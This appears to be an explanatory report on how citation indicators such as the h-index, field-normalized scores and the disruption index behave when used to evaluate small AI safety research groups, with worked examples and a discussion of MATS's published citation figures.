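Bornmann and Leibel distinguish noise, which is random variation in what authors choose to cite, from bias, which is a systematic tilt towards some papers for reasons unrelated to their influence. Averaging over more papers reduces only the noise, so defenders of citation analysis are only partly right when they say, as they often do, that its imperfections average out. If perfunctory citations are equally common for all kinds of safety research, a large enough sample will still rank groups correctly. But if they go mostly to papers on fashionable topics, a larger sample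 will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A small safety group has too few papers for the noise to average out, and it often works on an unusual topic, so this bias would also lower its ranking.

### How the h-index works

The physicist Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, as a single number for a researcher's whole record. A researcher has an h-index of *h* if *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each and the rest have no more than *h*. Hirsch wanted a measure that a few very popular papers could not inflate, and suggested it could also help prospective graduate students compare departments.

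To see how it works, take the group from the first section with 12 papers and 240 citations, and suppose that its papers have these counts, in descending order:

95, 48, 30, 21, 14, 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 1, 0.

The h-index is the last position in the list where the citation count is at least as large as the position. The seventh paper has 8 citations and the eighth has only 6, so the h-index is 7. The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

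| Publication record | Total citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|
| The original list | 240 | 7 |
| The top paper rises from 95 citations to 5,000 | 5,145 | 7 |
| The eighth paper rises from 6 citations to 8 | 242 | 8 |
| All 12 papers have 10,000 citations each | 120,000 | 12 |
| Another group has 13 papers with 13 citations each | 169 | 13 |

A group's h-index cannot exceed its number of papers, so a group with 12 papers can score at most 12. Even if those papers had transformed its field, it would rank below a group with 13 little-read papers that had 13 citations each. This limit is irrelevant for university departments with thousands of papers, but a small safety group can easily reach it. Hirsch recognised a related problem, warning that the index undervalues an author with a few seminal papers and that a low *h* does not prove a lack of merit.

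In *The inconsistency of the h-index*, Waltman and van Eck (2011) found a deeper fault, which is that combining researchers into groups can reverse their ranking. Suppose two researchers each have seven papers with 9 citations per paper, and two others each have six papers with 10 citations per paper. The researchers in the first pair each have an h-index of 7, and those in the second each have an h-index of 6. If each pair forms a group, the first group has 14 papers with 9 citations each and an h-index of 9, while the second has 12 papers with 10 citations each and an h-index of 10. The group of lower-ranked researchers now ranks higher, even though the papers and their citations are the same.

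They also pointed out that the definition is arbitrary. Hirsch could just as well have required *h* papers with at least 2*h* citations each, which would give the group in the example a score of 5. Waltman and van Eck preferred to count the papers above a fixed citation threshold, which avoids these reversals. The threshold is also arbitrary, but it is explicit. A group with 12 papers still cannot score more than 12, although an analyst can instead report the percentage of its papers above the threshold.

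Co-authorship also makes the h-index less reliable. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, tested how well various indicators correlated with scientific awards among the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of four fields, including computer science. The average correlation for the h-index fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019, as author lists grew. When they divided each paper's citations by its number of authors before computing the index, the correlation was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019.

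An analyst can apply the same correction to a group by using fractional citations. If half the authors on every paper in the example belong to the group, its h-index falls from 7 to 5. Koltun and Hafner studied famous individuals, so it is unclear how much the correction would help with small organisations, but trying it takes almost no effort.

### What MATS reports about itself

At least one safety organisation advertises its h-index. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that 631 researchers have taken part in the fellowship programme since late 2021, and that the programme has helped produce more than 220 publications, with over 19,000 citations and an "organizational h-index of 59".

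An h-index of 59 means that the 59 most cited papers have at least 59 citations each. The other 161 or so can have at most 59 each, or about 9,500 between them, so the top 59 account for at least half of the total. This is good evidence that other researchers have noticed a lot of the fellows' work, and that the programme's reputation does not rest on two or three lucky successes.

MATS's citation figures are not evidence of how much it contributed. One paper it features, on language models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has 19 authors, and MATS highlights only one in its listing. A total that gives MATS full credit for such papers includes much work by people at AI companies and universities. MATS also names no database and gives no rule for deciding what counts as a MATS paper, so nobody else could reproduce the figures from its announcement.

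The figures also change quickly. In an earlier post recruiting for its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported over 150 papers, over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. Citations have since grown more than two and a half times, while the number of papers has grown by about half. Citations may have grown faster because older papers became popular, a few papers were cited heavily, or MATS changed how it counts.

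Citation counts depend heavily on how long researchers have had to publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists an average of 33 citations per fellow for a cohort with about two years to publish, and 2.2 for a cohort with about six months. It warns against comparing the two directly and calls publication a narrow outcome. MATS also says 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, which is arguably more relevant to a training programme than any citation count.

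The h-index of 59 is particularly useless for comparing MATS with a small research group, because the group would need at least 59 papers to match it. Writing that many could take eight researchers a decade or more.

### Safety work that citations undervalue

Some safety research is on topics where many more papers could cite it. Suppose researchers publish 5,000 papers a year on training language models and 200 on AI systems that hide their intentions. If 1% of the papers on each topic cite a given result, a result about training gets 50 citations a year and one about hidden intentions gets 2. The result about hidden intentions could be just as good, and more important to a funder worried about catastrophe.

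In Riedel and Deibel's data, papers on the borderline of their subject, such as those closer to autonomous vehicles or the interpretability of neural networks, had wider audiences and could dominate the citation counts. Their ranking of top papers therefore depended heavily on which borderline papers they included. Hirsch had noted the same problem in physics, where people outside the mainstream do not reach the very high h-indices of those working on popular topics.

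Citations from neighbouring fields do not necessarily make up for a small audience. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly cite people in their own community. A paper about AI takeover therefore cannot count on many citations from people who study algorithmic discrimination, even if some of its methods would be useful to them. Dividing a paper's citation count by its field's average helps only if the analyst can find the right field, and databases may not have one for a topic this small.

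Original work is often recognised late because other researchers need time to see its value and change their plans. This is a problem for a safety group whose grant comes up for renewal after two years. The speed of AI research may make this problem worse, since a paper that nobody notices at first may be out of fashion before others see its value. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) examined citations in papers on reward models, which score an AI system's outputs during training. It found that 62.2% went to papers less than two years old, compared with 46.8% in the older field of evaluation metrics. But researchers who mostly cite recent work may also recognise a good idea sooner. Theory probably moves more slowly than reward modelling, so the risk is greatest for groups whose ideas take years to develop.

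A report that persuades a developer to fix a flaw in an AI model before release may earn no citations, because the engineers and managers who act on it are not writing papers. Even if the group later publishes the report, researchers have little reason to cite a finding about a model that the developer has already changed.

A group that releases a popular test has a large advantage in citation counts, because papers that report a score on the test normally cite it. An evaluator who looked only at citations would conclude that building tests is far more valuable than running them. Thelwall and colleagues argue more generally that citations best reflect impact on other scientists, and may undervalue research whose strength is its rigour, novelty or effect on society.

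### Do small teams do more original work?

One citation-based indicator seems to favour small teams. The disruption index is meant to identify papers that replace earlier work instead of adding to it. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors should cite it without also citing the papers it drew on. The usual formula is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The index runs from −1 to 1. If *F* is 18, *B* is 12 and *R* is 70, the paper scores 6/100, or 0.06, which makes it slightly disruptive.

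In 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans applied the disruption index to more than 24 million papers and found that small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. They urged funders to examine the role of small teams, which a small safety group could quote in a grant application. But in 2025, Petersen and colleagues reported the opposite. They argued that disruption scores had fallen over the decades because the number of citations in the literature had grown, at the same time as teams were growing.

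Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the dispute with a multiverse analysis, which runs every plausible version of a statistical model to see whether the result depends on arbitrary choices. They used 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005 and varied the definition of the index, the number of years over which they counted citations, and the factors they controlled for. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 of the resulting 320 models and significantly more disruptive in 38. After Leibel and Bornmann discarded the models they considered poorly justified, such as those that ignored differences between individual authors, 60 were left. Of these, 58 supported Wu and colleagues and none significantly contradicted them.

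The effect was robust but tiny. On average, moving from two authors to seven lowered the disruption score by about 5% of a standard deviation, while the gap between a typical author and one in the top tenth for disruption was 30% of a standard deviation. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that, for practical purposes, small and large teams contribute about equally to disruptive research.

Even a large effect would have given funders little information about small safety groups. The study measured team size by the number of authors on a paper, which can be much larger or smaller than the research group. A group of eight, for example, can write papers with twenty outside collaborators. About four-fifths of the papers were in biology and medicine, and only 1% were in engineering.

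The index is also a poor fit for safety research. It inflates the scores of papers with few recorded references, so Leibel and Bornmann kept only papers whose references were all in their database, about 2% of the total. Many safety papers cite forum posts and web-only reports that databases do not include, so a careless analyst could mistake missing references for originality. Some papers' scores also take more than ten years to stabilize, longer than many safety groups have existed.

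### What safety researchers think of the same papers

The most direct test of citation counts in this field would be to ask safety researchers which papers matter and compare their answers with the counts. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The nearest equivalent is *Citations versus expert opinions* (2020), which analysed citations to mathematics papers that the American Mathematical Society had selected for its Featured Reviews.

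People who study alignment use citation counts because they are convenient. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) began with 576 papers, sorted them by Google Scholar citations as a "weak proxy" for quality and impact, and kept 94 for close reading. This is a sensible way to save time, but a neglected paper is likely to stay neglected because people surveying the literature start with the most cited work.

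An inexpensive but proper test would be to ask thirty safety researchers to name the ten papers by other people that had most changed their own work, then look up the citations. The researchers should not see the counts first, because citation counts affected ratings in the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues. They should also come from several parts of the field, including theory and model testing, because thirty interpretability researchers would mostly name interpretability papers.

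## Adjusting citations for field and age

Researchers cite far more in some fields than in others, so a raw citation count means little without the field's norm for comparison. *Towards a new crown indicator* (Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, 2010) tracked journal articles and reviews from 1999 in seven fields. By the end of 2008, the average paper had 28.9 citations in biochemistry and molecular biology, 9.4 in economics and 3.4 in mathematics. Citation counts also depend on a paper's age. The same biochemistry papers had averaged only 0.5 citations at the end of 1999 and 7.3 two years later, and the averages rose roughly linearly over the whole decade.

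In a theoretical paper also titled *Towards a new crown indicator*, Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010) attribute the citation gap between fields to differences in how many references a typical paper has, how old those references are and how often authors cite work from other fields. Uneven database coverage adds to the gap.

Adjusting for these differences can change a comparison substantially. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (Waltman, Calero-Medina and colleagues, 2012) compared 500 universities. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Massachusetts Medical School averaged 14.46 and 14.37 citations per paper, but papers in MIT's fields generally get fewer citations than medical papers. After the adjustment, MIT scored 2.17 and ranked 1st, while the medical school scored 1.40 and ranked 50th.

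### From a count to a score

Field normalization treats a paper's citations as the product of the normal citation level for papers of its kind and the attention this paper attracted relative to them. If *c* is the citation count, *e* the normal level and *s* the relative attention, then *c* = *e* × *s*, and so

*s* = *c* / *e*.

Here *e*, the expected number of citations, is the average for papers of the same field, year and type. A mathematics paper from 1999 with 17 citations by the end of 2008 scores 17 / 3.4 = 5. A biochemistry paper with the same 17 citations scores 17 / 28.9, or about 0.6. The formula assumes that a field's citation habits multiply every paper's citations by the same factor. This is only roughly true, but using the formula is clearly better than treating the two papers as equals.

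Document type matters because review articles tend to collect more citations than ordinary papers, while a letter to a journal gets about a quarter as many. But adjusting for it can distort the scores of safety groups that write technical reports. A database may put an AI evaluation in the same category as thousands of government and engineering reports that hardly anyone cites, so five citations could produce an absurdly high score. Comparing a research report with papers on the same subject is more sensible, whatever the database calls the report.

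Papers that belong to two fields need a further step. Suppose a paper on AI policy has 5 citations, and the average is 3 in one of its fields and 7 in the other. Waltman and colleagues showed that the analyst should average the paper's scores in the two fields, 5/3 and 5/7, to get about 1.19. This keeps the average score of all papers in the database at exactly 1. Using the midpoint of 3 and 7 as the expected value would give this paper a score of 1, but would not keep the database average at 1.

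### One very famous paper

For a group with *n* papers, the formula for the mean normalized citation score (MNCS) is

MNCS = (*c*₁/*e*₁ + *c*₂/*e*₂ + … + *c*ₙ/*e*ₙ) / *n*.

Commercial tools offer the same indicator under other names. According to *Field normalization of scientometric indicators* (2018), it is called "category normalized citation impact" in InCites and "field weighted citation impact" in Scopus and SciVal.

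Most papers get few citations and a handful get very many, so one paper can dominate an ordinary average. Thelwall (2016), in *Three practical field normalised alternative indicator formulae for research evaluation*, proposed taking logarithms first. The mean normalized log-transformed citation score (MNLCS) is

MNLCS = (ln(1 + *c*₁)/*l*₁ + ln(1 + *c*₂)/*l*₂ + … + ln(1 + *c*ₙ)/*l*ₙ) / *n*,

where *l*ᵢ is the average of ln(1 + *c*) over all papers from the same field and year as paper *i*. Thelwall adds 1 to each count because zero has no logarithm. The world average is again 1.

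The top-10% share ignores the exact counts. If *t* of a group's *n* papers are among the 10% most cited of their field, year and type, then

top-10% share = *t* / *n*,

and the world average is 10%.

The twelve-paper group from the previous section has citation counts of 95, 48, 30, 21, 14, 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0. In this example, all its papers come from one field and year, in which the average paper has 15 citations, the average of ln(1 + *c*) is 2.0, and a paper needs 35 citations to reach the top 10%. The table shows what happens if the most cited paper gains many more citations.

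| Indicator | Top paper has 95 citations | Top paper has 5,000 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean normalized citation score | 1.33 | 28.6 |
| Score on logarithms | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| Top-10% share | 17% | 17% |

The University of Göttingen came second of the 500 universities in the Leiden Ranking by mean normalized citation score (MNCS), with a score of 2.04, largely because of one 2008 article with over 16,000 citations. Without that article, it would have scored 1.09 and come 219th. It came 238th by top-10% share, which Waltman and colleagues consider the most important of their impact indicators because of this kind of distortion. One popular benchmark could distort a safety group's MNCS even more, because the group has perhaps a dozen other papers to dilute the effect, while Göttingen had thousands.

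Ignoring the famous paper may also be wrong. A funder who hopes for one breakthrough in fifty papers wants to know when a group has produced it, but the top-10% share counts a paper that changed the field the same as one that barely crossed the threshold. Using logarithms of citation counts preserves some of the difference, but it also gives a lot of weight to small differences between rarely cited papers. Going from 0 citations to 1 adds as much to the score as going from 47 to 95. For a small group, the best solution is probably to report the top-10% share, name the famous paper and read it.

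### The dispute over the crown indicator

The MNCS became standard only after a bitter argument in 2010. The Centre for Science and Technology Studies at Leiden University, which evaluates research for universities and governments, had for more than a decade used what it called its "crown indicator":

(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ).

Dividing a group's average citations per paper by its average expected citations gives a ratio of averages. The mean normalized citation score (MNCS) is an average of ratios, calculated by dividing each paper's citations by its expected citations and then averaging the results.

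Opthof and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Caveats for the journal and field normalizations in the CWTS ("Leiden") evaluations*, called the old method "seriously flawed". Their example, taken from one of Leiden's own papers, is a group whose four papers have 17, 4, 6 and 8 citations and expected values of 23.7, 3.0, 4.1 and 4.1. The crown indicator divides the totals, 35 / 34.9, which gives 1.00. Averaging the four separate ratios (0.72, 1.33, 1.46 and 1.95) gives 1.37. Three of the four papers were cited more than expected for their field, but the crown indicator gives the other one about two-thirds of the weight because its field has a high expected value.

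They also recalculated the record of a professor of biomedical engineering in Amsterdam, this time against the averages of the journals in which the professor had published. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.91, which was no longer significantly below the world average. The choice of formula made a large difference because the professor published in both engineering journals with few citations and medical journals with many.

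One of Opthof and Leydesdorff's arguments was weak. They claimed that the rules of arithmetic require division before addition, but van Raan, van Leeuwen and colleagues at Leiden (2010) replied in *Rivals for the crown* that those rules only tell people how to read a formula. A ratio of totals is often the right choice. For example, to find income per person in the European Union, an economist divides total income by total population rather than averaging each country's income per person.

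Moed (2010) offered a better defence in *CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre*, arguing that a group's papers form one programme and that other researchers cite a few of them as "flags" for the whole. If so, it should not matter whether a group has two papers with 50 citations each or ten with 10 each. This plausibly describes many safety groups, which outsiders know by one or two papers. But it does not explain why papers in heavily cited fields should get more weight. The two formulas also give the same answer if all of a group's papers come from the same field and year.

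Leiden conceded the point about fields. Waltman and colleagues showed that its old crown indicator could reverse the ranking of two groups that made identical progress. Suppose one group has a single paper with 3 citations in a field where the average is 1, and another has a single paper with 12 where the average is 6. The first group leads by 3 to 2. Each group then adds an uncited paper with an expected value of 2. The crown indicator falls to 3/3 = 1 for the first group and 12/8 = 1.5 for the second, so the second now leads. Under the MNCS, the scores become 1.5 and 1, so the first group stays ahead.

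The change made little difference to large institutions. Among 365 universities, the old and new indicators had a correlation of 0.98. Among 158 Dutch chemistry groups, Waltman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85, with large differences between the two indicators for some groups. Readers of an old evaluation of a small group should therefore check which formula it used. Some institutions kept the ratio of averages for years afterwards, including a centre in Leuven that still used it in 2018, according to *Revisiting Relative Indicators and Provisional Truths* (2018).

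Bornmann, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2011), in *Principles for comparing sets of documents in citation analysis*, thought it premature to end the debate because the new indicator still took ordinary averages of very uneven data. They preferred percentiles, which record the share of comparable papers that a paper outranks. Percentiles also require a judgement about weights. On a scale of 100 ranks, a paper in the 78th percentile counts twice as much as one in the 39th, while on the six-class scale of the US National Science Foundation it counts three times as much. *Remaining problems with the "New Crown Indicator" (MNCS) of the CWTS* (2010) accepted the new formula but objected that Leiden still relied on a database's subject categories to define fields, which is a more serious problem for AI safety than the use of averages.

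### Which field does alignment belong to?

A paper on AI alignment could count as AI, as AI safety, or as part of a smaller specialty such as reward learning. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that publishes data on research, has calculated citation averages for the first two. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covered about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, which averaged 33 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, which averaged 28 citations each, again compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

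These figures are weak evidence against the worry that safety research has a small audience, because ETO uses what it calls "a very broad definition" of safety. The prominent topics in its earlier analysis included algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. A machine-learning classifier picked the articles, and ETO warns that it sometimes includes papers that do not belong. The averages are therefore of very little use for estimating how many citations to expect for a paper on AI control or alignment theory.

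Suppose a paper on AI control has 14 citations. The table uses ETO's newer averages and a made-up average of 5 for a small group of closely related papers. A real analysis would need a separate average for each year, but ETO's figures pool several years.

| Reference set | Average citations | Score of a paper with 14 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, broadly defined | 28 | 0.5 |
| All of AI | 16 | 0.9 |
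| Closely related papers | 5 (hypothetical) | 2.8 |

The same paper can score well below average or nearly three times the average, depending on the reference set. An analyst who wants a particular result can easily find a set that produces it, so it is important to choose the set before looking at the scores.

Comparing a group's citations with those of all AI articles is simple and puts a safety group and a university lab on the same scale, but it raises the scores of groups that work on popular topics. By ETO's figures, an article that is only typical for safety scores 28/16, or 1.75. A group working on an unpopular topic gets no such advantage.

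Comparing with AI safety alone removes this bonus only if the definition of AI safety fits the work being evaluated. Under ETO's definition, a theorist is compared with people who work on fairness and explainability. A narrower definition would suit the theorist better, but researchers disagree about where to draw the boundary. The average score in the set is also always 1, so the analyst can no longer tell whether safety research gets more attention than the rest of AI.

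### Clusters built from citation links

Using an algorithm to group papers that cite each other can avoid some of these arguments. *The development and application of a bibliometric strength, potential and risk analysis* (Iping, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Erasmus MC, a Dutch university hospital, adopted this method. The hospital had long compared its papers with the averages of broad journal categories. This was unfair to small or niche fields, such as plastic surgery, medical ethics and rare diseases, because the categories mixed specialties with different citation habits. The hospital now compares each paper with others from the same year and the same cluster, using about 4,000 clusters that cover all of science.

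Clusters would plausibly help safety groups for the same reason, but safety research does not fit neatly into them. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched a citation-based map of science for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which tries to teach AI systems what people want. They started with 42 clusters that contained relevant keywords, read titles and abstracts, and kept eight, with 15,197 papers in total. The largest, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Toner and Acharya warned that the clusters they left out probably contained other relevant papers. Some work on reward learning, for example, might be in a general reinforcement learning cluster.

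While they were writing, a major update to the map in August 2021 also replaced all eight clusters with similar but not identical ones. If a funder had used the old clusters to score a group, the update could have changed the group's score without any new papers or citations.

In a very small cluster, a group may be compared mostly with itself. Suppose a group founded a topic and wrote half the papers on it. Its papers average 20 citations, and everyone else's average 10. The cluster average is 15, so the group scores 1.33, although its papers get twice as many citations as other people's. A group's score moves closer to 1 as its share of the cluster's papers grows.

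Even perfect clusters would not help a funder choose between topics, because field normalization removes differences in citation rates between fields whatever their cause. It corrects an unfair disadvantage when a topic has few citations because it is new and difficult, but it can also hide the fact that a topic is rarely cited because its results are of no use to anyone.

### What happens to work between fields

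Many evaluations still use journal categories because databases supply them. According to *The Operationalization of "Fields" as WoS Subject Categories (WCs) in Evaluative Bibliometrics* (2014), the Web of Science categories were created to help people find literature and only later became a standard for evaluation. Opthof and Leydesdorff cite an estimate that the categories are correct in about half of cases. Van Raan and colleagues disagreed, and said they knew of no convincing evidence of large-scale errors. The disagreement matters more for a group with twelve papers, where even two or three misclassifications would distort the results, than for a university with thousands, which can tolerate many more.

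Groups that work where two categories overlap are especially at risk of unfair comparison. *Partition-based Field Normalization* (2013) points out that the standard method calculates their expected citations partly from papers elsewhere in each category, where researchers may have quite different citation habits. An AI governance group that publishes between computer science and political science could have this problem with nearly everything it writes.

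Evaluators sometimes judge papers by the journal's prestige instead of by citations, which can be worse for interdisciplinary work. In *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2011) compared three leading business schools with three British units in innovation studies, the study of how innovation happens and its effects. Many innovation studies units had joined or formed links with business schools, so assessors were going to judge their work as business research. The business schools did better on an official ranking of business journals, but citation indicators did not support their lead.

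The top journals in the ranking covered a narrower range of disciplines than the lower ones. This put the innovation researchers at a disadvantage regardless of the quality of their papers, because their work connected economics and management with subjects such as energy and medicine. The citation data were too noisy to show that the innovation units were better than the business schools, but they suggest that the ranking wrongly treated conformity to a discipline as quality.

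A funder who ranks safety groups by their papers at leading machine-learning conferences could make the same mistake about a group that combines machine learning with law or economics, even if specialists in both fields value its work.

Evaluators can also adjust for citation habits without defining fields. Leydesdorff and Opthof (2010), in *Normalization at the field level*, proposed dividing each citation by the number of references in the citing paper. A citation from a paper with 50 references counts as 0.02, and one from a paper with 20 counts as 0.05. This suits groups whose readers come from several fields. But Rafols and colleagues noted that it may not correct for differences in how much each field publishes, so work on a topic with few publications could still be at a disadvantage.

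The method also needs complete reference lists. In OpenAlex, a safety paper that cites mostly forum posts might appear to have only five references. Each citation it makes would then count as 0.2, ten times as much as one from a paper with 50 references. Rafols and colleagues excluded citing papers with ten or fewer references to prevent such extreme weights, but in AI safety this rule might exclude many of the most relevant citing papers.

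### Recent papers and unstable averages

Most small safety groups are young, and the adjustment works worst for recent papers. The average mathematics paper from 1999 had 0.2 citations at the end of 2000, so a paper with one citation scored 5. If that paper got no more citations over the next two years, while the average rose to 0.8, its score fell to 1.25.

One of the Dutch chemistry groups that Waltman and colleagues studied shows how much this can matter. It had 15 papers from 1994 to 2000, about as many as a small safety group might have. From the figures they list, the group scores 1.7 on the old crown indicator and 3.1 on the MNCS. Three papers from 1999 account for about two-thirds of the MNCS total, although together they had only 34 citations. One of them had the group's highest score, 11, with just five citations, because its expected number of citations was 0.45. Van Raan and colleagues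 found the same pattern among medical researchers in Amsterdam, and many of the extreme scores disappeared when they counted citations for two more years.

Early citation counts also predict later ones poorly. For the mathematics papers, the correlation between counts at the end of 1999 and at the end of 2008 was only 0.25. It rose to 0.59 for counts at the end of 2000 and 0.74 for counts at the end of 2001. In biochemistry, where citations come faster, the figures were 0.55, 0.79 and 0.88. AI researchers cite new work quickly, so AI safety is probably closer to biochemistry than to mathematics, at least outside theory.

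But AI safety is also growing fast, which makes the expected value unstable. By ETO's count, annual output grew 312% between 2018 and 2023. Papers from 2025 get many of their citations from papers written in 2026, so their average citation count can jump when a large conference's proceedings enter the database. A score calculated in June could differ noticeably from one calculated in December.

A calendar year is a crude unit for comparing citations to recent papers. At the end of 2026, a paper from the start of January 2025 has had 24 months to collect citations, while one from the end of December has had only 12. If every paper gets one citation a month and papers appear evenly through the year, the average for 2025 is 18. Dividing each paper's citations by that average gives the January paper a score of 1.33 and the December paper 0.67, although both are cited at the same rate. These differences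 roughly cancel out over a large university's output, but they may not for a small group, which might publish most of its papers just before one conference deadline.

The obvious remedy is to leave out the newest papers. When Waltman and colleagues excluded papers with less than a year to earn citations, the correlation between the old and new indicators for the chemistry groups rose from 0.85 to 0.91. An analyst can go further and use a fixed citation window, counting only the citations each paper receives within a set period after it appears. This gives every paper the same time to earn citations, but in December 2026 a 24-month window would exclude everything from 2025 onwards. A group founded in early 2025 would have no score, which is arguably correct.

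Waltman and colleagues also suggest supplementing the MNCS with an indicator based on the journals where papers appear, because a journal indicator is much less sensitive to very recent papers. Given what happened to innovation studies, relying on journals seems risky for any safety group that works between disciplines.

Preprints also complicate the adjustment because the analyst has to choose between the preprint date and the publication date. Suppose a group posts a preprint in October 2024, a conference publishes it in July 2025, and it has 20 citations by the end of 2026. If papers from 2024 average 25 citations by then and papers from 2025 average 10, the paper scores 0.8 by its preprint date and 2.0 by its publication date.

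This can favour university labs even when the analyst follows the database consistently. Suppose a lab and a safety group post preprints on the same day in October 2024, and both receive the same number of citations. The lab's paper is later published at a conference, so the database dates it to 2025 and compares it with younger papers. The safety group never submits its preprint, so the date stays at 2024 and the expected value is higher. With the averages above, the lab's score would be two and a half times the group's. To prevent this, the analyst has to date every paper by its first public appearance, which is tedious because the reference set contains thousands of papers.

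## How many papers a reliable comparison needs

Citations are spread very unevenly across papers, so much of a small safety group's citation average may be luck, even after an analyst has listed the group's papers, divided the credit and adjusted the citations.

Statisticians call this uneven spread skewness. Thelwall and Fairclough (2017), in *The Accuracy of Confidence Intervals for Field Normalised Indicators*, model it with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the citation counts follow a bell curve. When they fitted this distribution to articles from 55 subject categories, the logarithms typically had a standard deviation of about 1.1. With that much spread, about 71% of papers get fewer citations than the average. In one of the most extreme fields they simulated, papers averaged 469 citations and the top paper had 46,548.

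A paper with a normalized score of *s* adds *s*/*n* to the average of a group with *n* papers. A paper with a score of 20 adds only 0.01 to the average of a university with 2,000 papers, but it adds 1 to the average of a group with 20 papers, which is enough to lift that average from poor to respectable.

Skewness also tends to lower small groups' scores. Most papers receive fewer citations than average, so a group with ten papers will usually score below 1 even if it is as good as the rest of its field. Occasionally such a group publishes a very highly cited paper and scores far above 1. A ranking by average score will therefore tend to have small groups at both the top and the bottom, even if size is unrelated to quality.

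### Resampling a group's own papers

A stability interval shows how much an indicator depends on particular papers. The usual way to calculate one is called bootstrapping:

1. List the normalized scores of the group's *n* papers.
2. Draw *n* papers at random from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some papers will come up twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate the indicator for the papers drawn.
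4. Repeat this many times, usually 1,000.
5. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% stability interval.

As an example, take a group with five papers that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 5.0. Its mean is 1.5. Three of the possible resamples look like this:

| Papers drawn | Mean |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 1.2, 5.0 | 1.44 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 1.2 | 0.64 |
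| 0.4, 0.7, 1.2, 5.0, 5.0 | 2.46 |

The full interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.3, so the group could be well below the world average or far above it. Most of this width comes from the top paper. A resample of *n* papers misses it with probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is 33% for five papers and approaches 37% as *n* grows.

In *Bootstrapping to Evaluate Accuracy of Citation-based Journal Indicators*, Andersen and Haustein applied the method to 2,699 medical journals. In dentistry, the intervals separated the most cited journal from the fifth but could not clearly separate the first four, whose averages depended heavily on a few papers.

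Resampling can mislead for small groups because it only reuses papers the group has already written. A small group that has not yet had a highly cited paper gets a narrow interval around a low score, which looks like strong evidence of mediocrity. The interval also doesn't account for the other errors described so far, such as missing papers or a badly chosen field.

### Drawing small samples from large universities

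In 2020, three analysts at the company that owns Web of Science tested how many papers a reliable average needs. They chose ten universities, each with 21,000 to 28,000 journal articles and reviews from 2014 to 2018, and calculated each university's average normalized score from all of them. They then drew 10,000 random samples of 20 papers from each university and checked how far the sample averages were from the university's overall average. They did the same with samples of 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 papers.

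With samples of 20 papers, the variance of the sample average was above 0.5 for every university and above 1 for seven of the ten. A variance of 1 means a standard deviation of 1, equal to the world average, so a university with a true score of 1.5 could easily score 0.7 in one sample and 2.3 in the next. The variance fell to around 1 or less at 50 papers and to 0.5 or less at 100.

The analysts suggested 200 papers as a possible minimum, though they thought smaller samples might be acceptable alongside expert review. Even 200 papers were not enough to rank all ten universities. When they marked one standard deviation on either side of each average, the two lowest and three highest universities could be distinguished, but the five in the middle effectively could not. This was a lenient test, because about a third of samples fall outside one standard deviation.

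Data from the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) show how much one paper can raise an average. UNAM's most cited paper received about 418 times the world average in citations, and its second most cited received 91 times. The analysts collected each UNAM researcher's best paper and drew samples from these 2,714 papers. A sample of 20 had less than a 1% chance of including the top paper, but any sample that did averaged more than 20 times the world average. Even in a sample of 1,000, the paper raised the average by about 0.4. A small safety group with one member who co-wrote such a paper would seem to be among the best in the world, at least if the analyst gave the group full credit for it.

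Selecting the best papers did not make the averages steadier for samples of a given size. It removed many rarely cited papers and raised the averages by a factor of 2.5 to 3, but it also increased the spread. A funder who asks each group for its best papers therefore gets better material to read, but should not expect a more reliable citation average.

These results apply only roughly to safety groups. A university's papers range from medicine to history, while a small group's papers come from one or two fields and may vary less. But the group's papers also share authors and ideas, so they provide less information than the same number of randomly chosen papers would.

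Rowlands, a research information specialist at King's College London, ran a similar experiment on 52,118 of the college's papers, using field-weighted citation impact, SciVal's version of the normalized score. Rowlands took smaller and smaller random samples, from 99% of the papers down to 0.1%, or about 52, and calculated the mean and its stability interval each time. The mean became less stable as the samples shrank, because a single highly cited paper, included by chance, changed it more. Rowlands saw no sensible justification for quoting the indicator to two decimal places, but warned that results from one institution might not apply elsewhere.

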